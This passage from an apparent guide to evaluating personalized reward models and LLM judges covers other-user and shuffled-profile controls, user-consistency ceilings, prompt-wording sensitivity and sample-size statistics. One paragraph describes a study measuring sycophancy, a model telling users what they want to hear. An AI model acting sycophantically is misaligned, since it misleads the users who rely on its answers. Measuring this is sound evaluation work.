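Here y₁ is the output written for user 1, and r₁ is that user's reward model. In the public-speaking example, the practical user's reward model gave 7.1 to the practical tips and 3.9 to the answer about Aristotle. Suppose the rhetoric student's model gives them 4.1 and 6.9. The personal gain is then 3.2 + 2.8 = 6.0. If better editing raised the score of the tips by 1 for both users, the gain would be 4.2 + 1.8, still 6.0. General quality that raises both users' scores equally therefore cancels, as do the constants. If one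 user's scores are spread much more widely than the other's, the evaluator should standardize both sets first.

The same design works for win rates. Suppose the output written for the practical user beats the one written for the student in 70% of comparisons when the judge has the practical user's profile, and in 55% when it has the student's. The student's output then wins only 45% of the time under the student's profile. On average, users' own outputs win 57.5% of the time. No personalization would give 50%, so the 70% alone would have exaggerated the effect.

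### The other-user control on real preferences

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* applies this control to large sets of real choices. The method gives each user a reward model with two parts, one shared by everyone and one fitted to that user. The researchers ranked each user's held-out pairs with the user's own reward model, then with the model of another user chosen at random.

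| Dataset | Users | Pairs per user | Accuracy gain, own over other user's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic users with known preferences | 60 | 240 on average | 40 points |
| PRISM | 1,029 | 15 held out (median) | About 0 |
| Community Alignment, choices by people in five countries | 200 | 225 (median) | About 0 |

The fitted models beat the original reward model on Community Alignment by about three points, but setting the personal part to zero changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from preferences that the users shared. With only the original reward model for comparison, the gain could have been mistaken for successful personalization. Avoiding this mistake requires a generic baseline trained on the same users' pooled choices.

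The method may have been too weak to detect personal preferences. To test this, the researchers gave two groups of users in the PRISM data artificial, opposite preferences. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so the method can detect a strong preference with as little data as PRISM has. On Community Alignment, users with 200 or more pairs showed no gain from personalization either.

The paper acknowledges that weaker preferences, or ones that the reward model represents differently, could still exist. P-GenRM, which takes past choices and stated preferences as text, improved on a generic model on PRISM. The paper's result is therefore evidence against this way of fitting personal weights, and weaker evidence that users' tastes don't differ.

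The same paper found a data error that these controls could have exposed. In the code released for LoRe, preferred responses were plain text, while rejected ones were formatted as programming lists, with brackets and quotation marks. A model could therefore identify the preferred response from punctuation alone, and accuracy reached about 98%. After the error was corrected, accuracy fell to about 59%, no better than that of the original reward model. Correspondence with Bose and colleagues indicates that the error also affected LoRe's published accuracies, so its 71% on PRISM is no longer reliable. The other-user control would have raised suspicion, because a model fitted to a different user could have used the same punctuation to identify the preferred response.

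### A shuffled profile

Shuffling the profile removes information about the user's tastes but keeps the length and format. If the profile is a list of past choices, the evaluator can swap the "preferred" and "rejected" labels on a random half of the choices. The subjects and wording stay the same, which avoids the main problem with using a random user's profile as the control. If the profile is a description, the evaluator can draw each attribute from a different person.

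Hong and colleagues used a scrambled profile to check why their evaluator had become more favorable to personalized answers. The true profile had reduced the evaluator's preference for profile-free answers by 7.7 points. Scrambling the profile removed 57% of that reduction, or about 4.4 points. The remaining 3.3 points apparently didn't depend on having the right profile.

They also tested whether the profile's content affected their reward model's accuracy. An empty placebo changed accuracy by 0.1 points, while reversing all seven attributes changed it by 7.3 points, so the model was clearly responding to the content. These results don't show that it interpreted every attribute correctly, and a stricter test of whether it responded properly to users' technical proficiency found no significant effect.

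Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is Personal*, ran several controls side by side on six tasks, such as writing headlines and paraphrasing tweets in a user's style. They measured how much each set of records raised the log-probability of the correct output, per token, compared with no profile:

| Records in the prompt | Gain in log-probability |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 0.041 |
| Matched records from other users | 0.024 |
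| Records with the users' actions shuffled | 0.018 |
| Records from random users | 0.012 |
| Another user's whole profile | 0.005 |

Other people's matched records produced nearly 60% of the gain. Replacing the user's profile with other people's data had even less effect on output quality. On an index where the user's own profile scores 100, matched records scored 99.1 and another user's whole profile scored 98.0.

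A shuffled profile can contradict itself, which may lower the model's score below what it would get with no profile. The evaluator should therefore report the generic baseline, the score with no profile, alongside the shuffled-profile score. If both are 72%, the shuffled profile did not lower the score. If the baseline is 72% and the shuffled profile gives 65%, seven points of the gap between the true and shuffled profiles come from the shuffled profile making the output worse.

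### A ceiling from the user's own consistency

No model can perfectly predict someone who doesn't always make the same choice. To measure users' consistency, the evaluator asks them to repeat some comparisons after a few days without seeing their earlier answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants did this after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% when they had originally called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, and some of the mismatches may be changes to "about the same" rather than reversals.

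The repeat rate isn't quite the highest possible accuracy. Suppose a user picks the response they usually favour with probability p, independently each time. The two choices match if both are the favourite or neither is:

repeat rate = p² + (1 − p)²

A repeat rate of 68% gives p = 0.8, so a model that always knew the favourite would be right 80% of the time. But the same repeat rate could also arise if the user were certain about 36% of the pairs and chose at random on the rest. The best possible accuracy would then be only 68%. For a repeat rate c, the ceiling lies between these two cases:

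c ≤ highest possible accuracy ≤ (1 + √(2c − 1)) / 2

Asking about each pair more than twice would narrow the range, but even a rough range helps in interpreting results. The paper's own reward model predicted 72.8% of strong preferences, which is better than it looks because the ceiling for those choices is somewhere between 74% and 85%.

The ceiling also limits win rates. If users pick the answer they usually favour only 80% of the time, a system that always gives that answer will win 80% of comparisons. For ratings, the evaluator can check how often the user chooses the higher-rated output and compare that figure with the same ceiling.

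### How 76% becomes a gain of four points

Suppose a personalized reward model ranks 1,000 reference pairs from new users, and those users later repeat 82% of their choices:

| Information given to the reward model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own profile | 76% |
| A similar user's profile | 74% |
| No profile | 72% |
| A shuffled profile | 71% |
| A random user's profile | 66% |

The profile raises the share of pairs the model ranks correctly by four points, from 72% to 76%. This is a net gain, so the model might have corrected 90 pairs with the profile and made errors on 50 that it had ranked correctly without it. Only two of the four points depend on using this user's profile rather than a similar user's. If the only control were a random user's profile, the gain would appear to be ten points.

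A gain of four points may still be respectable. With a repeat rate of 82%, the ceiling is between 82% and 90%, so a perfect model could gain only 10 to 18 points over the generic baseline. Four points is 22% to 40% of that possible gain.

The reward model in *UXBench Pro* showed a similar pattern on 800 pairs of real choices, with 76.9% accuracy without a profile and 81.9% with one. Accuracy rose by 14 points on pairs that depended on the user's preferred style and by 6 points on those that depended on long-term preferences, but it didn't improve on pairs that depended on the user's current situation or underlying need. Human annotators averaged 82.7%, apparently without seeing the profiles, which suggests that the conversations already revealed much of what each user wanted. A model could score higher than the annotators, because they were guessing at other people's choices.

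### How much room a dataset leaves

The team that had tested GPT-4 as a judge later proposed a way to estimate the possible gain before training anything. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, define the *room for personalization* as the gap between a generic model's accuracy and the user's own consistency. As a stand-in for the generic model, they calculated how often the majority's choice matches each user's. The last column follows from their figures:

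| Dataset | Pairs with any disagreement | Majority-vote accuracy per user | Consistency | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-Soups | 100% | 51–59% | 100%, by construction | 41–49 points |
| Reddit TL;DR | 49% | 81–87% | Unknown | 13–19 points if users are fully consistent, 3–9 if they are 90% consistent |
| PersonalLLM | 87% | 33–93% | 100%, by construction | 7–67 points, depending on the user |

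On P-Soups, following the majority preference is little better than guessing for any of the six users, so a method that learns their preferences can gain more than 40 points. Such a gain is weak evidence that the method would work as well for real people, because the dataset's designers deliberately gave the users opposite preferences.

Annotators mostly agree on TL;DR, so even a perfect personalized method could improve only slightly. Dong and colleagues suggest that human consistency probably doesn't exceed 90%, which would leave room for 3 to 9 points of improvement. In their experiments, nearly all the methods performed about equally well on this dataset. A null result on TL;DR therefore doesn't show that a method can't personalize.

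In PersonalLLM, the potential gain from personalization varies widely among the eight simulated users. The majority's choice is wrong two times out of three for one user, who could gain 67 points, while another could gain only 7. An average over all eight would hide most of this variation.

These majority-vote figures probably overstate how well a generic model would do. The majority includes the user's own vote, which matters in small groups. If five people all voted at random on every pair, each would still agree with the majority 69% of the time. Leaving out each user's own vote would give a fairer estimate. A generic model also has to predict choices on new pairs instead of looking up the votes.

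### Checking safety and reasoning

A model can pass all of these controls and still have become worse at other things. Dong and colleagues call this the *personalization tax*. They took a reward model already trained for safety and reasoning, fine-tuned it on individual users' choices, and tested it on RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models. Its performance on safety and reasoning fell by as much as 20%. The losses were substantial after training on P-Soups and PersonalLLM, the datasets where predictions of users' preferences improved most, but safety and reasoning stayed largely stable after training on TL;DR.

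The experiment measured how the reward model ranked responses, so it doesn't show that any chatbot gave more dangerous answers. But a system trained to score highly on that reward model could learn the same errors. An evaluator can check the system directly by running the same safety and reasoning tests three times: with no profile, with the user's profile and with another user's profile.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) uses this design to study *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It runs the same 3,298 test prompts under 13 conditions, including no profile, a matching profile and a mismatched one. Some conditions also put a 32,000-token conversation before the prompt. If sycophancy rises equally with either profile, the likely cause is that the model was given a profile at all. If it rises only with the matching one, the model is probably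 adapting to that user's views. The conditions with a long conversation but no profile show how much of the change comes from added context alone.

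## How prompt wording changes the scores

The practical user's profile might read "wants short, practical advice" or "prefers brief answers with concrete steps". Both give an evaluator the same information, so the choice between them should barely affect a score that reflects the user. In experiments, however, rewording often changes scores and sometimes changes which system ranks first.

### Where wording enters each method

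Five kinds of wording can vary. The table shows which models receive each one:

| Wording | Win rate | Rating | Likelihood-based accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's question | Both systems and the judge | System and reward model | System |
| Description of the user | Personalized system and judge | System and any reward model that takes a written profile | System |
| Amount and format of the history | Personalized system and judge | System and reward model | System |
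| Judge's instructions | Judge | Only a reward model that takes instructions | None |
| Rating scale | Only a judge that scores each answer | Only a reward model that writes its score as text | None |

Prompt wording affects both what a system writes and how a judge or reward model scores it. To measure the effect on scoring alone, researchers can save the outputs and reword only the judge's or reward model's prompt. They can then test the systems separately on reworded questions.

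Ratings, choices between two answers, and likelihoods are all sensitive to prompt wording. Guan and colleagues single out rating, which is partly right because a judge's verdicts are less stable when it gives a number than when it picks one of two answers. Most of the evidence comes from general evaluation, where the evaluator has no information about a particular user.

### Rewording a judge's instructions

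Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, gave 25 judges 880 items, each under two instructions meant to ask the same thing. One pair asks whether a statement is "factually correct" or "accurate". Judges can disagree with themselves even on identical prompts, so the researchers also repeated instructions unchanged. They then measured how much further agreement fell when the wording changed:

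| Task | Possible answers | Agreement lost to rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Check a statement | Yes or no | 5.7 points |
| Pick the better response | A or B | 4.5 points |
| Pick the more relevant passage | A or B | 3.4 points |

Picking the better response is the task closest to what a judge does for a win rate. The average loss on this task is modest, and there isn't enough evidence that it exceeds two points, the study's threshold for practical importance. But the judges differed a lot. Gemma 4 31B lost 0.4 points, while Llama 4 Scout lost 13.1. Model size didn't predict stability in the one model family compared, so evaluators need to test the judge they plan to use.

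Much of the loss on coherence comes from the five-point scale. When the researchers merged the scores into two groups, 1 to 3 and 4 to 5, the loss fell from 18.1 points to 7.4. Most of the original disagreements were by a single point. A coarser scale is therefore more stable, but it will miss small improvements.

Even a minor omission from the prompt can change scores. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) removed the list of valid scores from a judge's prompt, and about 30% of the scores changed by one point. The paper describes this as harmless, partly because Gemini 2.5 Pro either matched the human score both times or missed it both times on 439 of 495 items. This test is lenient because it counts an item as stable even if the judge was wrong both times.

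*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) found larger effects with five wordings and five judge models. When a judge repeated the same prompt, its verdicts agreed at a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89. The average kappa across wordings was 0.40 in the paper's main table, although the text also gives 0.24. Ten human annotators who worked from the same wordings reached 0.80.

Some of those wordings weren't quite equivalent. For example, "clear and easy to comprehend" is a stricter criterion than "understandable". The annotators' high agreement suggests that such differences explain only part of the judges' instability.

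*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested choices between two responses. Two judges each answered ten questions 20 times under each of two prompt templates. Changing the template changed which response won most of the trials in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question. With so few combinations, the true share could be anywhere from about 10% to 50%.

### Rewording what a reward model scores

A reward model that returns only a number usually has no instructions to reword, but its score still depends on how the question and response are worded. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered these texts in 28 ways, including paraphrases, typos and extra quotation marks, and checked whether ten leading reward models still ranked response pairs correctly. Seven of the ten return a score for each response, and the most accurate of those seven lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes.

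Some of the changes were adversarial, so the total overstates the effect of ordinary rewording. But simple formatting changes also mattered. Swapping the final-answer formats of the two responses to a mathematics problem cut one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. In a separate test of a reward model that the researchers trained themselves, paraphrasing lowered scores by 5 to 12 points, depending on the subject.

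Paraphrasing did much less harm on *Personalized RewardBench*, probably because a reworded response still covers the user's criteria, even though it might lose the tone the user likes.

### Rewording and likelihoods

Likelihood scores depend on the exact words in the prompt. A profile that mentions "techniques" will probably raise the probability of a response that contains "techniques", even though "methods" would describe the user equally well. Small changes per token can add up to reverse a ranking. If rewording the profile raises the log-probability of a 100-token response by an average of 0.05 per token, the response's total rises by 5, which is enough to overtake a response that was less than 5 ahead and whose total stayed the same.

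Razin and colleagues' paraphrasing results suggest that likelihoods are more sensitive to wording than ordinary reward scores. Bellibatlu and colleagues also cite Hua and colleagues' argument that much of the reported prompt sensitivity of language models comes from likelihood scoring and rigid answer matching, and that using a model judge reduces it. This evidence is general, but it gives no reason to exempt alignment accuracy from Guan and colleagues' criticism of rating.

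### The format of the user's profile

*Personalized RewardBench* directly tests how to present a user's history. The researchers retrieved the ten items most relevant to the new question from the user's past questions and accompanying explanations. They then tested reward models with no profile, with this raw history, and with a list of criteria that another model, the *planner*, inferred from the history and the question.

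Adding the raw history lowered accuracy. Using the inferred criteria consistently reversed the drop and often raised accuracy above the level with no profile. The paper attributes the drop to how standard reward models are trained: they learn from questions and responses alone, so a block of old posts is unlike anything in their training.

The recovery may not be due entirely to the format. The planner learned to infer criteria from training examples, so it may also have learned what people typically want from answers to such questions. Running the planner on another user's history would show how much of the recovery depends on this user.

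A short written summary of the user is a third format. The researchers trained five kinds of personalized reward model on two Llama base models, with and without such a summary. Four of the five appeared earlier. The fifth, GPO, is a method for learning preferences from a few examples. The table shows how the summary changed accuracy, in points, averaged over the three subject areas:

| Reward model | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
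|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | −1.9 | +1.9 |
| GPO | +2.1 | +1.0 |
| VPL | +1.4 | +2.4 |
| PAL | −5.9 | +5.5 |
| SynthesizeMe | −2.2 | −0.3 |

The same summary helped Bradley–Terry and PAL on one base model and hurt them on the other. PAL often scored close to chance, so its large change may mean little. Still, an evaluator can't assume a format that works for one reward model will work for another.

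The amount of profile information in the prompt can also change the scores. When Dong and colleagues cut the OpinionQA profiles to the three most important features, GPT-4's agreement with users fell from 63% to 61%, and with only the least important feature it was 59%. On PRISM, agreement was 73% with the full profile, 71% with the top three features and 73% with only the least important one, which also suggests that the judge made little use of the profile there.

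Shortening the profile also changed a judge's reported certainty. On PRISM, Command R+ reported high certainty on 149 cases with the full profile and was correct on 89% of them. With three features, it reported high certainty on 305 cases and was correct on 74%. Keeping only high-certainty verdicts would therefore have left more verdicts with the shorter profile, but less accurate ones.

A judge with position bias might also give more weight to the first or last preference in a profile, so the order of the items is worth testing.

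### When rewording changes the ranking

If a new wording adds half a point to every system's average, the ranking stays the same, provided the evaluator scores all the systems under one wording. The shift becomes a problem when someone compares a new system's score with an old one obtained under different instructions.

Prompt wording can also stretch or compress a judge's scoring scale. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) simulates judges that become harsher, become more generous or avoid extreme scores, without changing the order of individual responses. Even when that order stays the same, the order of the systems' average scores can change. Suppose System B's two answers score 9 and 4, and System A's both score 6. B leads by 6.5 to 6. If a new wording makes the judge avoid extreme scores, the 9 might become a 7 and the 4 a 4.5, while the 6s stay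 the same. B's average is then 5.75, so A leads.

Subasic and colleagues measured how often rankings change by ranking four language models under each of five prompt wordings, using 100 samples per task. Kendall's tau compares two rankings and is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Task | Average tau between wordings | Comparisons in which rank positions changed |
|---|---|---|
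| Response quality, everyday dialogue | 1.00 | 0% |
| Dialogue quality, Topical-Chat | 0.83 | 10% |
| Response quality, persona-based dialogue | 0.80 | 10% |
| Summary quality | 0.64 | 40% |
| Correctness of factual answers | 0.18 | 43% |

For correctness, one model ranged from first place to last depending on the prompt wording, even though individual scores were more stable for correctness (average kappa 0.47) than for response quality (0.28). This is probably because the four models were nearly tied on correctness, so small shifts were enough to reorder them. The stability of individual scores therefore doesn't reliably show whether a ranking is stable.

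These were general comparisons between different models. A personalized system and the same model without the profile will often be closer in quality, so prompt wording may change their ranking more easily, but this experiment didn't test that.

### A test with several wordings

Before looking at any scores, the evaluator writes roughly five wordings of the prompt and asks people outside the project whether the wordings all call for the same judgment. If the prompt includes a user profile, every wording of the profile must also state the same facts. "Likes short answers" and "dislikes detail" are not equivalent, because some people want short but detailed answers. The evaluator then uses each wording to score the same stored outputs from every system.

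Suppose a reward model that takes written instructions rates Systems A and B from 1 to 10, with these averages:

| Wording | System A | System B | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 | 6.6 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 5.8 | +0.4 |
| 3 | 6.9 | 7.5 | +0.6 |
| 4 | 6.4 | 6.3 | −0.1 |
| 5 | 5.7 | 6.1 | +0.4 |
| Average | 6.10 | 6.46 | +0.36 |

A's score varies by 1.5 points across the wordings and B's by 1.7, but most of that variation doesn't affect the comparison because the two scores rise and fall together. B's lead varies by only 0.7 points, from −0.1 to +0.6. The evaluator should report that range, the average lead of 0.36, and the fact that B leads under four of the five wordings. Someone who compared A's score from wording 3 with B's from wording 2 would wrongly conclude that A was ahead by 1.1 points.

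Wording 4 should stay in the results. The evaluator can look for the answers that caused the reversal, but dropping a wording because it gave an unwelcome result would defeat the purpose of fixing the wordings beforehand. Even a lead under all five isn't conclusive, because if B led under only 55% of all reasonable wordings, B would still lead under all five of a random selection about 5% of the time.

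A win-rate ranking that puts system B first holds under a new wording if B still wins more than half of the comparisons. For likelihood-based accuracy, the evaluator rewords the question or the profile and checks whether the same system still ranks more pairs correctly. Counting the pairs whose ranking flips also helps, because newly correct pairs can offset newly incorrect ones and leave the accuracy unchanged.

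The evaluator should also repeat one wording unchanged, using the setup that will produce the final scores. A small wording effect is reassuring only if the judge gives nearly the same verdicts when the prompt doesn't change. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through a direct connection and then through an agent harness, software that sent it items in batches of 50. Its agreement with itself on coherence fell from 99.8% with the direct connection to 68.4% with the harness. The further drop in agreement from rewording the prompt appeared to shrink, from 20.6 points to 12.4, because the judge was already so inconsistent when the wording stayed the same.

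### Reducing the sensitivity

The simplest way to reduce the effect of wording is to average scores over several wordings. On three datasets with human scores, Subasic and colleagues found that scores from the original wordings correlated with people's judgments at 0.42 to 0.49, while the average over five wordings correlated at 0.54 to 0.55. They acknowledge that some of the gain may come from judging repeatedly rather than from varying the wording.

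Correlations were higher, from 0.55 to 0.63, when the analysis kept only scores that more than half of the prompt wordings produced. However, on tasks with more than two possible answers, about 41% of cases had no majority score. Excluding those cases probably leaves the easier ones.

Using five wordings takes five times as many judge calls as using one. The researchers cut this to about two calls per item with a classifier that predicts when the first verdict will match the majority. They trained the classifier on about 370,000 examples, so this is practical only if the evaluation program is large or a classifier already exists. Averaging can't remove a bias that all the wordings share, such as a preference for long answers.

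Explicit criteria leave less for the evaluator to interpret. The planner in *Personalized RewardBench* is one way to produce them. *P-Check* (Seo and Lee, 2026) trains a personalized reward model to generate a checklist, and reports better accuracy and robust results outside the training data. Whether scores stay stable when the prompt is reworded needs a separate test. Generating criteria also takes another model call, and a wrong criterion will affect every score based on it.

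A third option is to train the reward model on paraphrases. Wu and colleagues penalize it for giving a response y and its paraphrase ỹ different scores:

loss = (r(x, y) − s)² + α · (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

Here s is the human score, and a larger α makes the penalty stronger. On ordinary chat, the penalty cut the average accuracy lost when texts were altered from 15.3 points to 7.9, but accuracy on the original texts fell from 93.6% to 90.5%. On safety questions, the new model was less accurate on both the original and altered texts.

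This remedy has another drawback for personalization, because the wording of an answer may be what the user cares about. A reward model trained to ignore the difference between "use" and "utilize" will be worse at scoring answers for someone who wants plain English. Paraphrasing only the question and the profile would avoid this problem, although Wu and colleagues found in early trials that paraphrasing prompts worked less well than paraphrasing responses.

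## Sample size, averaging over users and cost

An evaluator has to decide how many users to include and how many comparisons to collect from each. The overall score is imprecise if there are too few users, and the evaluator can't tell which users the model serves badly without enough comparisons from each one.

### Twenty comparisons from one user

Suppose a model ranks 14 of one user's 20 reference pairs correctly, or 70%. For a proportion p based on n independent comparisons, the usual formula is:

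standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. Here the standard error is 10 points, so the interval is 70% plus or minus 20 points. The model's true accuracy for this user could be anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to about 90%. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 5 points would take about 320 comparisons, which is more than most people will make.

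The formula also breaks down in small samples. If the model ranks all 20 pairs correctly, the standard error is zero, as if its accuracy were certain to be 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 questions and found that such intervals were usually too narrow. Even with 100 questions, a nominal 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, where z is 1.96:

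(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

This gives 48% to 85% for 14 correct out of 20, and 84% to 100% for 20 out of 20.

Chance can also make accuracy appear to differ between users when it doesn't. If the model's true accuracy were 70% for each of 100 users, with 20 pairs per user, the lowest observed accuracy would typically be about 45% and the highest about 95%.

### Comparisons from the same user are correlated

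Those 100 users supply 2,000 comparisons in total. If all of them were independent, the interval around an average of 70% would be plus or minus 2 points. But a model that misjudges someone's taste for short answers will probably get many of that person's pairs wrong, so each further comparison from the same person adds less information. The standard correction is:

effective number of comparisons = N / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

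Here N is the total number of comparisons, m is the number per user, and ρ is the correlation between two results from the same user. The denominator is called the *design effect*. With 20 comparisons per user and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, so the 2,000 comparisons are as informative as about 690 independent ones. The interval widens to plus or minus 3.4 points.

At an average accuracy of 70%, even a correlation of 0.1 means that users' true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 14 points. That value is plausible, since *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives a usual range of 0 to 0.20 for people in the same group. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, allowing for the correlation among six comparisons from the same context widened the intervals by 11% to 27%, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.05 to 0.12. Intervals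 can widen much more than this. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that the standard error on one reading-comprehension test tripled once he allowed for questions that shared a passage.

For a fixed number of comparisons, it is better to have more users:

| Users | Comparisons per user | Effective number | 95% interval around 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 183 | ± 6.6 points |
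| 100 | 20 | 690 | ± 3.4 points |
| 500 | 4 | 1,538 | ± 2.3 points |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | ± 2.0 points |

Collecting more comparisons from the same users soon adds little information. If comparisons by the same user have a correlation of 0.1, 100 users can't provide more information than 1,000 independent comparisons, however many each user makes.

In practice, the evaluator doesn't need to know the correlation. The simplest approach is to resample whole users:

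1. Draw 100 users at random from the 100, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all of each drawn user's comparisons, for every system, and recompute the score.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

*LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) resamples participants this way because each gave several answers. When it compares two sets of answers from the same people, it draws the same participants for both. It also widens the intervals when it makes several comparisons, which is sensible when testing all 15 pairings of six systems.

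Resampling needs a reasonable number of users. *GYROval* (2026) cites a conventional minimum of about 50 groups (here, users) and warns that with 11 to 20 groups, tests meant to have a 5% false-alarm rate actually have a rate of 8% to 12%. If many users answer the same prompts, as in the P-Soups experiments, the evaluator should resample prompts too.

Averaging over users requires a record of who made each comparison. The Chatbot Arena data in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) don't identify voters, so the analysis treats each vote as coming from a different user, even though one person may have cast several.

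### When one comparison per user isn't enough

Asking 2,000 people one question each gives the most precise win rate, but it can't show which people the system serves badly. It also can't show which system has the higher average score across users. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) explains why, using the Bradley–Terry model.

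Suppose 60% of users score System B 2 points above System A, and the other 40% score A 5 points above B. Under the model, the first group chooses B 88% of the time and the second chooses A more than 99% of the time. B therefore wins 53% of single comparisons, but the average score difference (B minus A) is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 5 = −0.8, which favours A. An evaluation with one vote per user can't distinguish this population from one in which every user chooses B 53% of the time.

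Repeating the comparison with the same user and task can distinguish them. Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeats needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap between two systems' average scores. One of their methods needs only a constant number of repeats on average. They assume that each repeat is an independent choice, but people remember their earlier answers. They also put every user's scores on the same scale, which choices alone can't justify. An evaluator who only wants a win rate doesn't need the repeats.

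### Testing a gain on the same pairs

When two systems rank the same pairs, the evaluator should compare them pair by pair. In the earlier example, adding a profile raised a reward model's accuracy on 1,000 pairs from 72% to 76% by correcting 90 pairs and introducing errors on 50. The standard error of the gain depends on these two counts, b and c:

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The gain is 4 points, plus or minus 2.3 if the pairs are independent. Treating the two accuracies as coming from separate samples would widen the margin to plus or minus 3.8, leaving it doubtful whether the profile helped.

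Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, turns the calculation around to find the sample size a test needs:

pairs needed = (2.80 × s / gain)²

Here s is the standard deviation of the pair-by-pair differences, and 2.80 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a 4-point gain with the counts above would take about 680 independent pairs. If the differences have a design effect of 2.9, it would take about 1,970 pairs, or roughly 100 users with 20 pairs each. Detecting a 2-point gain would take four times as many pairs.

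Many published rankings don't meet this standard. Kotawala examined the nine score gaps between adjacent models in the top ten of MMLU-Pro, a general benchmark with 12,032 questions. The benchmark was too small to reliably detect four of the gaps when he treated the questions as independent, and six when he allowed for correlation within subjects.

### Two ways to average

The evaluator can average over all comparisons, which gives active users more weight, or compute each user's score first and then average the scores, which weights users equally. Suppose a model is 75% accurate for 90 users and 30% accurate for the other ten. The table shows how the two averages change with the number of comparisons each group supplies:

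| Comparisons per badly served user | Comparisons per other user | Average over comparisons | Average over users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22 | 74.6% | 70.5% |
| 20 | 20 | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| 110 | 10 | 50.3% | 70.5% |

If the ten users are rarely active, perhaps because the system serves them badly, they barely affect the average over comparisons. If they are very active, the average over users understates how many comparisons go wrong. Both averages are the same for the middle row as for a model that is 70.5% accurate for everyone.

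The average over users is the better default for personalization, since the aim is to serve each person. An average over samples and an average over groups of users can agree closely even if the model serves some small groups very well and others very badly, so their agreement isn't evidence that minorities are well served. Zhang and colleagues nonetheless conclude that P-GenRM doesn't overfit to the majority, based on its PRISM accuracy of 65.32% averaged over samples and 65.21% averaged over groups of similar users.

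The evaluator should therefore publish the distribution of users' scores, including the score of the worst-served tenth. Dong and colleagues report each user's accuracy alongside the average for this reason. *PAFO* (2026) reports accuracy separately for minority and majority users, then measures how unequal accuracy is across users and how steeply it rises as a user's preferences become more mainstream.

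Noise affects all these measures. If the true accuracy were 70% for everyone, the worst-scoring tenth of users would still average about 51% on 20 pairs each. To avoid mistaking chance for poor performance, the evaluator can use half of each user's comparisons to identify the worst-served users and the other half to measure accuracy for them. Groups defined in advance, such as users who ask for short answers, don't have this problem. But the evaluator may need to recruit more users for these groups, because ten users with 20 pairs each leave an uncertainty of at least 11 points either way.

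### Personal rankings on Chatbot Arena

Gârbacea and colleagues' study of Chatbot Arena users shows how hard it is to rank models for one person. They kept only 115 of the 13,383 people in a public collection of votes, those who had voted at least 25 times. Each of these users had written between 25 and 380 different prompts, with an average of 59.

The researchers ranked up to 20 models for each user in two ways. With Elo, every model starts at 1,000 points, and each vote moves up to 32 points from the loser to the winner. Unexpected wins move more points. Bradley–Terry instead fits all the user's votes at once. The correlations with the overall ranking leave out models the user never compared.

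| | Elo | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| 95% interval for the average | 0.39 to 0.48 | −0.01 to 0.10 |
| Range across users | −0.32 to 0.90 | −0.55 to 0.75 |
| Users with a statistically significant correlation | 42.6% | 9.6% |

The intervals for the averages are narrow because there are many users, but they are misleading. A user with only 25 votes may see each model two or three times, which makes that user's ranking noisy. This noise pushes the correlations toward zero, and adding more users doesn't correct that.

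Suppose all users had identical tastes, and the models' true win rates had a standard deviation of 15 points. By a rough calculation, a personal ranking based on 25 votes would then have a correlation of only about 0.43 with the shared ranking, and one based on 59 votes about 0.59. Noise alone might therefore produce something close to the Elo result. The lack of a significant correlation for most users also doesn't show that their tastes differ from the majority's, because users with few votes would often lack one even if their tastes matched.

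The lower Bradley–Terry correlations seem more likely to reflect greater sensitivity to noise than greater sensitivity to individual preferences, which is how Gârbacea and colleagues interpret them. A model that wins its only comparison can get an infinite Bradley–Terry strength and rank first, whereas one win changes its Elo rating only a little.

The researchers have some evidence that the differences between users are real. A model that used the topics and style of people's prompts predicted their personal ratings better than the average user's ratings did, with 35% less error for Elo and 12% less for Bradley–Terry. If the differences were pure noise, they wouldn't be predictable. But the test covered only 18 users, and the researchers also used those 18 to choose the model's design, which probably makes the result look better than it is.

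A direct check would be to split each person's votes in half, rank the models separately with each half, and compare the two rankings. If they hardly agree, the votes can't support a personal ranking. Gârbacea and colleagues also suggest ranking models for types of users, such as people who ask technical questions in formal language, which would give each ranking many more votes.

### A budget for six systems

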